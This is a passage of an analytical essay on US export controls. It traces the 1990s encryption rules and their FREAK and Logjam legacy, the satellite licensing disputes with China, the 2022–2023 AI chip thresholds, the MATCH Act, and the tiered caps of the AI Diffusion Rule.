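In 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that later became BIS, issued *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*. The rule moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. To export 56-bit products without key recovery, a manufacturer had to submit a business and marketing plan showing how it would develop or sell products with key recovery. The government would judge the company's good faith by factors such as the scale of its research and how soon it would name someone to hold the keys.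 Permission lasted six months and could be renewed if the company had met the milestones in its plan.

The new arrangement denied companies some of the usual protections of the Commerce list. President Clinton ruled that encryption exports could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products, and that the courts could not review whether such products were available abroad. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, also gained a role in reviewing licence applications.

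A company's promise to develop key recovery did not help the NSA read messages encrypted with the 56-bit product it was exporting. In that respect the condition resembles a demand that a chip buyer invest in the United States. But it was more closely connected to the control's original purpose than the condition in the ethane case was. If products with key recovery had become standard around the world, American agencies might have kept some of the access they feared losing. The administration also widened the control's purpose, stating openly in the rule that it was meant to serve law enforcement as well as foreign policy and national security. It was using exports to shape products that Americans would also buy.

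### Opposition and retreat

Companies complained that they were losing sales, but nobody knew how many. One trade association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while another estimated that $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Losses were hard to measure because a foreign customer might avoid an American supplier because of the export rules or the price. Some companies spoke to the council's committee only in confidence, because they feared public criticism might hurt their next licence application.

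Programmers and privacy advocates had other objections to the rules. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and someone else posted it online. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for almost three years over possible export violations, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges. Another programmer, Philip Karn, got permission to export a textbook containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. Critics argued that terrorists could simply type in the code from the book. The committee replied that typing it in was an extra step at which an adversary could make mistakes, though it also thought the rules looked ridiculous when taken to this extreme.

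The mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought the most important legal challenge, *Bernstein v. United States*. As a graduate student, he wanted to publish an encryption program and discuss it at public meetings, and in February 1995 he sued over the requirement to get a licence first. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case, finding that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. Another judge had dismissed Karn's similar suit a month earlier. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein, but the court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so there was no binding appeals court ruling in the case on whether such controls are constitutional.

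The key-recovery bargain had already collapsed. At the end of 1998 the Commerce Department stopped requiring business plans and six-monthly reviews, and let companies export 56-bit products after a technical review. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries, usually after a review. Some controls remain, as *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) notes, but the rules have loosened over the long term.

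### FREAK and Logjam

Many programs kept their weak "export-grade" encryption settings after the rules that had required them ended, so that they could still connect to older software. In 2015 researchers disclosed two weaknesses, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker who could interfere with a connection make modern software use those settings. The attacker could then break the encryption and read or change the traffic. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) traces FREAK to the 512-bit keys of the 1990s export rules and reports that a server used by the Australian state's online voting system still supported such keys during a live election. *The problem of popular primes* (Bokslag, 2016) explains that Logjam exploited a different method of agreeing on keys.

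American users were exposed too, although the limits had never applied to sales at home. *Security Survey and Analysis of Vote-by-Mail Systems* (2020) found that the voter registration websites of Florida and Pennsylvania were still vulnerable to Logjam, twenty years after the government had lifted most of the limits. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of website encryption, still checks for export-grade settings. Proposals to require security features in exported chips carry a similar risk, since a weakness in such a feature could outlast the policy behind it.

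## Communications satellites: trade quotas, missile diplomacy and the munitions list, 1988–2014

In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved communications satellites, along with commercial encryption, from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Encryption stayed there, but in 1998 Congress ordered satellites back onto the munitions list, where most remained until 2014. By the time Congress acted, three presidents had used satellite licences for purposes besides security, including protecting American rocket companies and persuading China to export fewer missiles.

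### Why a launch needs an export licence

In 1988 AsiaSat of Hong Kong and Aussat of Australia wanted to launch American-built satellites on China's Long March rockets. Western rocket failures in 1986 had created a backlog of satellites awaiting launch, and China was charging low prices to break into the market. *The international trade in launch services* (van Fenema, 1999) puts Aussat's potential saving at some $80 million, 20 per cent of the cost of its satellite system. The manufacturer, Hughes, needed a licence because sending a satellite to a Chinese launch site counted as an export, even if a foreign customer owned it. China's ambassador in Washington argued that the satellites would only pass through China.

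One risk was that Chinese engineers would study the satellite, so the two governments agreed that American guards would watch it around the clock and that China would receive only the information needed to attach it to the rocket. One of AsiaSat's owners told Congress that Chinese workers would only operate the crane.

The more serious risk was that American engineers would help China improve the rocket. China had developed the Long March from its long-range nuclear missiles and used the same boosters for both. *China* (Kan, 2003), a history written for Congress, reproduces a CIA comparison of eleven categories of rocket and missile technology. Six were the same, including engines and propellants, four were similar, including guidance, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists thought the overlap mattered less than the comparison suggests,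 because the Long March was longer than the missile, flexed more in flight and carried a bigger nose cone. Even so, anyone who explained to China why a rocket had failed might also help it build a more reliable missile.

### Quotas and minimum prices

Hughes lobbied for the licences. The rocket makers Martin Marietta and General Dynamics lobbied against the licences because they feared a state-run competitor would undercut them. President Reagan approved the licences in September 1988, on condition that China sign agreements on technology safeguards, liability for accidents and trade.

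The administration was open about using the licences as leverage for the trade agreement. A State Department official told Congress that if the satellites had been British, Washington could have vetoed the sale in CoCom on security grounds but could not have demanded a trade agreement. Van Fenema points out that it probably could have demanded one, since almost any British satellite would have contained American parts.

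The agreement, which the two governments signed in January 1989, allowed China to launch nine satellites for foreign customers by the end of 1994, at prices "on a par" with Western ones. A new agreement in 1995 allowed eleven more launches to the high orbits that most communications satellites used, in addition to four covered by the old agreement. The new text, which the Japanese space agency JAXA has published, also clarified that the two governments would normally presume a Chinese price fair if it was less than 15 per cent below a Western bid.

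These terms could be defended on security grounds, because the American armed forces needed a healthy domestic rocket industry to launch their satellites. But a minimum price did nothing to stop American engineers from passing on what they knew, and it might even have helped China's missile builders. Van Fenema notes that Chinese launch costs were low, so a Chinese company that still won a contract at the higher price would make a larger profit. The company selling the launches, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, was part of the state industry that also made missiles.

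### Waivers and missile promises

The Reagan administration also wanted China to stop selling Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. At the 1988 hearings a Defense Department official denied any direct link between these sales and the satellite licences, but pointed out that Reagan had approved the licences just after the Defense Secretary held successful talks in Beijing on arms sales. When some members of Congress tried to block the licences, National Security Adviser Colin Powell warned that the progress on missiles "could well be lost". Ten years later a senior State Department official openly called the launches a "carrot".

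Human rights became another condition in June 1989, after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. President George H. W. Bush suspended the licences, and in November Congress banned satellite exports to China unless the president reported political reforms there or found an export to be in the national interest. Bush used the national interest exception within a month. By February 1998 he and President Clinton had issued 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects, by Kan's count. The ban did little to stop exports, but presidents now had to decide whether to allow each project.

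Missile sanctions worked in a similar way. In 1991 the United States stopped approving satellite launches after finding that China had transferred missile technology to Pakistan. It waived the sanctions in March 1992, after China promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that limit missile exports. It imposed sanctions again in August 1993, over equipment for the same type of missile, and lifted them in 1994 after China made a more detailed promise.

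The State Department thought the 1993 sanctions stopped every satellite licence, while the Commerce Department thought they stopped none. The satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied for an exemption. Clinton chose an interpretation that freed two satellites on the Commerce Department's list and held back five on the State Department's list. In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites from the sanctions.

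According to a leaked memo, a National Security Council official proposed a larger bargain in March 1998, in which China would get a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions and a higher launch quota in return for more cooperation on missiles. Washington also linked launches to missiles in its dealings with Ukraine. In the preamble to their launch trade agreement, the U.S. and Ukrainian governments (1996) noted that Ukraine was keeping its commitments on missile technology.

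Limiting the spread of missiles was a security aim, and linking it to satellite launches made more sense than linking ethane to rare earths, because the same Chinese companies were involved in missiles and launches. But rewarding China with more launches increased the risk that the licences were meant to control, because it put American engineers in more contact with Chinese rocket builders. It is also unclear how much restraint the United States got in return. It agreed to resume processing satellite licences after China made another promise in November 2000, but less than a year later it imposed new sanctions over missile technology for Pakistan.

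### Two failed launches

In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed Apstar-2, a satellite built by Hughes. Hughes concluded that strong winds had caused the rocket's nose cone to collapse. During the investigation, Hughes showed Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on the nose cone and helped them improve their analysis of how the rocket and satellite would shake together in flight. A single Commerce Department licensing officer approved the release of Hughes's report to China without consulting the Defense or State Departments.

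In February 1996 another Long March rocket crashed into a village, destroying a satellite built by Loral. China reported six deaths, but the true number was probably higher. Insurers wanted experts from outside China to check the Chinese explanation, so Loral organised a review committee that included Hughes. Chinese engineers attended its meetings in California and Beijing. The committee agreed that a bad solder joint in the guidance system had caused the crash. It sent China a draft report before Loral consulted the State Department. Loral had believed it did not need a licence.

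The faulty solder joint was a simple problem, as Loral later stressed. Officials who reviewed the case in 1998 worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies find such faults. Better diagnosis and quality control could make every Chinese rocket and missile more reliable.

The case became a political scandal in April 1998, when the New York Times reported that Loral and Hughes were under criminal investigation. Two months earlier, Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for China despite a warning that this could harm a prosecution. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996, but an internal Justice Department memo reportedly found no evidence that the donations had corruptly influenced Clinton's decision. The department ended its criminal investigation in 2002 without charging either company. Loral agreed to a $20 million civil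 settlement with the State Department that year, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to a $32 million settlement in 2003.

A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox investigated the affair and published the Cox Report in May 1999. Its five Republicans and four Democrats all agreed that Hughes and Loral had broken export law. They concluded that the companies had made Chinese rockets more reliable and had provided information useful for future missiles. China did report 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002, but it had also been working on its own quality control.

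Other assessments found less damage. The Senate Intelligence Committee agreed that the information could improve China's missiles, but found no evidence that China had used American technology in the long-range missiles it had already deployed. The committee also thought help from other countries had probably mattered more. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said any transfers had improved China's missiles "only incrementally". The evidence that the companies gave China useful knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence that this changed the military balance.

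### Back to the munitions list

In October 1998, before the Cox Report came out, Congress passed a defence act that returned satellites to the munitions list from March 1999 and took away the president's power to remove them. Companies had to get a separate licence before helping to investigate a failed launch. They also had to pay for government monitors at foreign launches, except those in NATO countries and some other allied countries. Clinton signed the act but said he "strongly opposed" returning satellites to the list.

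Some of these provisions directly addressed what had gone wrong in the Hughes and Loral cases, but Congress also continued to protect the American launch industry. Before approving an export of missile equipment or technology to China, the president had to certify that it would not harm that industry and would not measurably improve Chinese rockets or missiles.

The change did little to help American rocket companies. China's commercial launches fell from four in 1998 to none from 2000 through 2002, according to figures that Kan reproduces. American commercial launches also fell, from 22 in 1998 to five in 2002, while those of all other countries rose from 14 to 19.

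### How much business the controls cost

The satellite makers said they were losing customers too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) summarises an official study from 2007. The study found that the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. It attributed lost foreign sales averaging $588 million a year between 2003 and 2006 to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for items on the munitions list.

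Foreign competitors began to advertise "ITAR-free" products, which appealed to customers because American controls applied to parts as well as whole satellites. Clinton had to issue a waiver before China could launch Sinosat-1, even though French companies had built it. Customers could avoid this step by buying from European manufacturers that used no American parts. The 2007 study concluded that the controls had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build their own space industries, much as critics now say that chip controls encourage Chinese companies to replace American chips.

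However, the American share of revenue would probably have fallen after 1998 even if Congress had left the rules alone, because the mix of satellites changed. In the late 1990s American companies were building large groups of low-orbit satellites for mobile telephone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar. Iridium then went bankrupt, and demand for such networks collapsed. Total demand for satellites also dropped after 2000, though that alone would not necessarily have reduced the American share.

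Orders for high-orbit satellites are a better test because they exclude those networks. According to the Satellite Industry Association, American companies' share of these orders, compared with European companies', fell from 76 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent in 2000. That was 19 of about 25 orders in 1997 and 13 of about 29 in 2000. The total rose, so the slump cannot explain the fall. At their 1997 share, American companies would have won about nine more orders in 2000.

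But those figures came from a trade association that was lobbying to change the rules, and it measured the change from the industry's best year. There were so few orders that a handful of decisions could change the percentages a lot. European companies were also getting better at making satellites. Slow licensing may not have been the main problem, since Congress's auditors found in 2001 that the State and Commerce Departments took about the same time to review licences.

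American companies clearly lost some business because of the controls. In 1999 Hughes lost a contract for a mobile telephone satellite system after the administration refused a licence because it feared that the Chinese military would use the system. That loss resulted from a security decision, and counting it as evidence that the rules were badly designed would be misleading. None of the estimates separates such cases from sales to allies that companies lost because of paperwork, or from sales they would have lost anyway.

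### The 2012 reform

Officials could make the case for reform without knowing the exact loss. *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, reported that satellites were the only dual-use goods that the law required the government to treat as munitions. It concluded that most communications satellites contained nothing critical to national security, and that strict controls did little good when customers could buy similar satellites elsewhere. The controls could even reduce what the US government knew about foreign space programmes, because it learned less about satellites with no American parts.

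The departments also found that the 1998 act directed monitors to the wrong places. In Russia, American companies had to guard a table built to hold a satellite even after the satellite had been moved. But the act did not require monitors when American and Russian engineers discussed modifying a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

The departments proposed moving ordinary communications satellites to the Commerce list, with looser rules for allies than for other countries. They still wanted controls because even these satellites could give a country with little space experience a basic military capability. They also wanted to keep help with foreign launches, the source of the trouble in the 1990s, on the munitions list.

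The Space Review reported that the House passed a defence bill containing a key reform provision soon after the study came out. In December 2012 Congress restored the president's power to decide which list satellites belonged on, but it kept the ban on exporting them to China. In 2014 the State and Commerce Departments issued rules that moved most commercial communications satellites to the Commerce list.

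## The October 2022 controls on chips for China

The United States loosened its satellite rules in 2014 partly because customers could buy similar satellites elsewhere. American companies had a much stronger position in advanced chips, and Washington went on to restrict those more tightly. On 7 October 2022 BIS limited sales to China of AI chips, supercomputer parts and equipment for making advanced chips. It said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation, its work on weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of its citizens. Three weeks earlier, the White House had described a broader aim of staying as far ahead of China in computing as possible.

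### The Huawei precedent

The chip controls grew out of measures against a single company. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with certain goods. Steinfeld explains in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that the stated reason was similar to the one given for ZTE, which had sent American goods to Iran in breach of sanctions.

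The listing hurt Huawei less than officials had expected. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China, a business magazine, that suppliers said their goods were not American exports because they shipped from outside the United States. In 2020 the Trump administration extended the foreign direct product rule, so TSMC needed a licence to make chips for Huawei in Taiwan. BIS also made refusal the default for licences covering almost anything relevant to 5G mobile networks. By then officials were presenting Huawei's own networks as the danger, and Iran mattered much less.

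In December 2020 BIS listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. BIS said it would normally refuse licences for anything needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, because such technology could support China's military modernisation. Steinfeld argues that the United States was now targeting Chinese companies to slow China's technological development, whether or not they had broken sanctions. Nineteen months earlier, officials had punished another company for its dealings with Iran, but they restricted SMIC because of what it might learn to make. Both reasons concerned security, but the second could apply to any Chinese company with advanced technology.

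### What BIS restricted and why

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required companies to get a licence to send China any chip that met two performance thresholds, or any computer containing one. BIS presumed that it would refuse most applications. Companies also needed a licence to supply chips and other listed goods for a Chinese supercomputer, which BIS defined as a system capable of at least 100 million billion 64-bit calculations per second within 41,600 cubic feet.

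The rest of the rule covered chipmaking. Companies needed a licence to supply any Chinese factory that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or better, or memory chips above certain limits. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to service non-American machines in those factories. BIS was more lenient towards factories in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries, and considered their applications case by case.

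BIS said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, improve its electronic warfare, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. These reasons fall well within the purposes that Congress set out in ECRA.

BIS did not ask for public comment before the rule took effect. It explained a year later that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. In August 2022, it had already told Nvidia privately that the company's two leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, needed licences for export to China. The H100 was about to enter full production, and The Wire China reports that officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it.

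### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest account of the broader aim on 16 September 2022. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, a policy he called a "sliding scale". But for technologies such as advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

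In the speech, Sullivan presented export controls as one part of a technology strategy that also included $52 billion for American chipmaking and research. He said keeping the country's edge in science and technology was both a domestic and a national security issue. He also said the controls on Russia had shown that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent harm. *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), from the law firm Covington, described the October rules as part of a new approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed.

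Sullivan's other formula was "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government should restrict only a few technologies, but very strictly. Biden told his staff to keep the chip controls narrow and to "use a scalpel", according to The Wire China. He told them to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more generally.

The two formulas are compatible, since a government could seek the largest possible lead in a handful of technologies. But "small yard" limits only how many technologies the government controls. It sets no target for how far behind China should be in each one, and a policy of keeping the largest possible lead has no obvious stopping point.

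The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described technological leadership differently. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it said that it had tried not to undercut American leadership or interfere unduly with trade. BIS thus treated leadership as a reason to limit the controls, much as parts of ECRA do. Officials in the same administration were therefore giving different accounts of what the controls were for. According to Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, has said that export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance.

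### How the thresholds worked

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. BIS measured calculating speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. It later named the result total processing performance (TPP). The threshold was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second (600 × 8) or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second (300 × 16).

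Nvidia lists the A100's speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,824. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that can skip zeros, but BIS does not count those.

The other threshold was a data link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed mattered because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The A100's link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and the H100's at 900. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800, which kept the 16-bit speed of the originals but had links of only 400. A chip needed a licence only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia could sell these in China without one.

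CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that in October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed test, which Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more were now controlled whatever their link speed, and these included the A800 and H800. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited a new "performance density" test with catching the two chips, but their TPP alone would have been enough to restrict them.

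Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Suppose Nvidia had split an A100, which measures 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0. According to a summary on Mondaq, the new rule restricted any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would have applied to all three.

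BIS also created a lower band for chips just below these limits, and companies had to report exports of these chips in advance. A data-centre chip could fall into this band with a TPP of at least 2,400, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368, about 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

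| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link (gigabytes per second) | Density | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

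By this measure the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's speed. But BIS no longer limited the link, and it had never limited how fast a processor could read its memory, so Nvidia could make both fast in the H20. This suited the chip to running AI models after training. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 anyway, and then used the chip in the bargaining that a later section describes.

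Nvidia could see from each new threshold what it could still sell, and BIS then had to decide whether the new chip was acceptable. In 2023 Commerce officials proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, a person familiar with the debate told The Wire China, but the White House and the other departments refused. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad, to stop chips from reaching China indirectly. It set a presumption of approval for most sales to those countries if the buyer was not Chinese.

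### The argument from military–civil fusion

Most of the Chinese companies that wanted these chips were civilian. The main justification for restricting sales to them was China's policy of military–civil fusion, which the US State Department defined as removing the barriers that separate civilian research and business from the armed forces and defence industry. Older export controls often depended on whether the seller knew that a buyer would use the goods for weapons. BIS argued that fusion made it much harder to tell which buyers would. A company might buy chips for a shopping website and later let a weapons laboratory use them. If neither the exporter nor BIS can find out, the only reliable control is to refuse civilian buyers too.

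BIS had some evidence for this. China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors in two supercomputers that BIS believed were involved in nuclear weapons work. BIS put the university on the Entity List in 2015, but in 2022 it said that ordinary controls would not be enough to keep American technology out of such projects. This is good evidence that the Chinese military wanted the technology, but weaker evidence that ordinary Chinese companies pass their chips to the army, because the university is openly military.

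Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, calls military–civil fusion vague and points out that every country's armed forces try to use civilian technology. Leading American AI companies work openly with the US military. He also argues that no military has yet gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative AI model. He sees the deeper motive for the controls as a race to build superintelligence, which American officials think could give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. If he is right, the controls are part of a contest over who leads in AI, and the military danger lies mostly in the future.

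The controls were meant to prevent a decisive military use, so the lack of one so far is not a strong objection. Sullivan answers the larger point by arguing that AI leadership is itself a military matter. He told The Wire China that the most advanced AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that the United States should never give up. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, he wrote that China has "no meaningful separation" between its military and civilian realms, so that civilian breakthroughs flow directly to the security services and armed forces.

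If Sullivan is right, a control on AI leadership is also a military control. But the two aims can lead to different rules. A government worried about particular weapons could relax its limits on chips that no longer made much difference to those weapons, while a government that wanted the largest possible lead would keep its limits fixed as its own chips improved. BIS set its main threshold just below the A100, a chip from 2020, and did not raise it in 2023 even though the H100 was three times as fast. That decision fits Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead better, although BIS could reply that a chip good enough to simulate a missile in 2022 was still good enough a year later.

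This purpose is wider than the one BIS gave, but it does not look like an attempt to make money for American companies. Nvidia lost sales of its best products, and China's share of its revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024. Its sales there still almost tripled in those years because demand for AI chips grew quickly.

### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

Controls on chipmaking equipment could not work for long without the Netherlands and Japan, where the toolmakers ASML and Tokyo Electron are based. The Biden administration negotiated with both governments for months before October 2022, but they were reluctant to join. The administration went ahead alone to show that it had "skin in the game", as Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, put it. In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in Washington, and by the end of the month both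 governments had agreed to adopt controls too.

Washington wanted Japan and the Netherlands to go further by covering more tools and more Chinese factories, and by stopping their engineers from servicing machines already in China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was "very willing to pressure them, threaten them", a person familiar with the talks told The Wire China. In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to advanced chipmaking equipment from anywhere in the world, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, says Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing military AI, but was also following the United States. He thinks the Japanese government decided it could accept losing Chinese business but not a conflict with Washington.

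The allies had some reason to suspect a commercial motive. American toolmakers, which compete directly with ASML and Tokyo Electron, were complaining that the controls put them at a disadvantage. Washington was also subsidising its own chip industry. BIS said in 2023 that it shared concerns about an "unlevel playing field" for American companies.

Those facts do not prove that the motive was commercial. If a Japanese company sells China a machine that an American company is barred from selling, the control fails and the American company loses business. Washington would therefore have made the same request of its allies whether it cared more about China's army or about American toolmakers.

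### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would turn these requests into an ultimatum with a 150-day deadline. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original bill would also ban sales to China of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which ASML makes, and name five Chinese chip companies for tighter restrictions.

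The best security argument for the bill is about maintenance. American companies may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. A ban on new machines does less harm to a factory if manufacturers keep servicing the machines it already has.

A revised text from the same month, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would give allies 240 days, which could be extended once by up to 60 days. The United States could then claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine that had any American content or contained chips made with American tools. It could lift its controls on a country's exports once that country had adopted matching controls.

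This version still has a security purpose, but its supporters also openly want to protect American companies from competitors in allied countries. The Commerce Secretary could not use the extension in a way that would harm American companies' "technology leadership" relative to companies from those countries. Keeping Applied Materials ahead of Tokyo Electron, for example, does not weaken China's military. The Senate sponsors' announcement, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), similarly promised to "level the global playing field for U.S. tech".

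The Dutch government has objected strongly to the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could stop ASML from doing business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales. JPMorgan estimates that the restrictions could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*).

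In late 2026, supporters were trying to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, but in December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the act might be delayed until 2027. President Reagan tried a measure similar to the act in 1982, when he extended his pipeline ban to European companies, but their governments ordered them to defy it. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would find defiance harder because their machines depend on American parts.

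## The AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed its 2022 and 2023 chip controls at China and other countries it considered risky. In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended them to the whole world through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and it also controlled some AI models. It exempted close allies from most of these requirements and capped what almost everyone else could buy. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

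BIS called the rule "a logical extension" of its earlier controls, but its concerns had changed since 2022, when it worried that the Chinese armed forces could make use of even a few advanced chips. By 2025 it worried that large clusters of chips in any country could train models that help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and that someone might steal the models or divert the chips to China. BIS also hoped that slowing the spread of the most advanced models would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards before those models reached the rest of the world.

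### Who was in which tier

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said these governments had taken steps to prevent diversion, and companies there were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies from the top tier could receive chips in any of these countries without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the tier, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model.

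The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS left its strict rules for them unchanged and would normally refuse a licence.

Every other country was in the middle tier, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article in an investment newsletter, puts the number at more than 120. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so the rule divided a single market in which goods normally move freely. Sweden was in the top tier although it joined NATO in 2024, and Poland had been a member since 1999. BIS did not explain why it placed each country where it did.

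### What the caps meant in chips

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), the measure behind its chip thresholds. From 2025 to 2027 each middle-tier country could install licensed chips with a combined TPP of 790 million. One Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so the allocation came to 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824, or about 49,900 H100s. The same division gives the other limits:

| Limit | TPP (millions) | Equivalent in H100s |
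|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025–27 | 790 | 49,900 |
| Country allocation if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 | up to 99,800 |
| Vetted company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Vetted company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Vetted company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

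The limits for vetted companies were all exact multiples of 15,825, so BIS probably chose round numbers of H100s and multiplied by the computing power of one H100. Because the rule limited total computing power, a country that bought chips that were twice as powerful could buy only half as many.

The exemption for small orders was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. A buyer could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, as long as it bought them directly and not through a distributor. These chips did not count towards the country's allocation, which covered only licensed chips. For a bigger order, the seller needed a licence. BIS would normally approve applications until the country reached its allocation, then refuse them.

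BIS considered models dangerous enough to control once their training took more than 10^26 calculations. A middle-tier country could have trained a model at that threshold in about 58 days if it had put its whole allocation of about 50,000 H100s in one place. This assumes that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed of 989 trillion calculations per second, a plausible rate for training, and so did about 2 × 10^19 calculations per second between them. The caps would still have kept these countries behind the leading American companies, which were planning much larger clusters. BIS made the same point when it wrote that buyers in these countries could develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

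### Vetted companies

A company could become a "validated end user", a buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted in advance. Chips sold to such companies would not count against their host country's allocation, according to the BIS document *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule offered two versions of this status.

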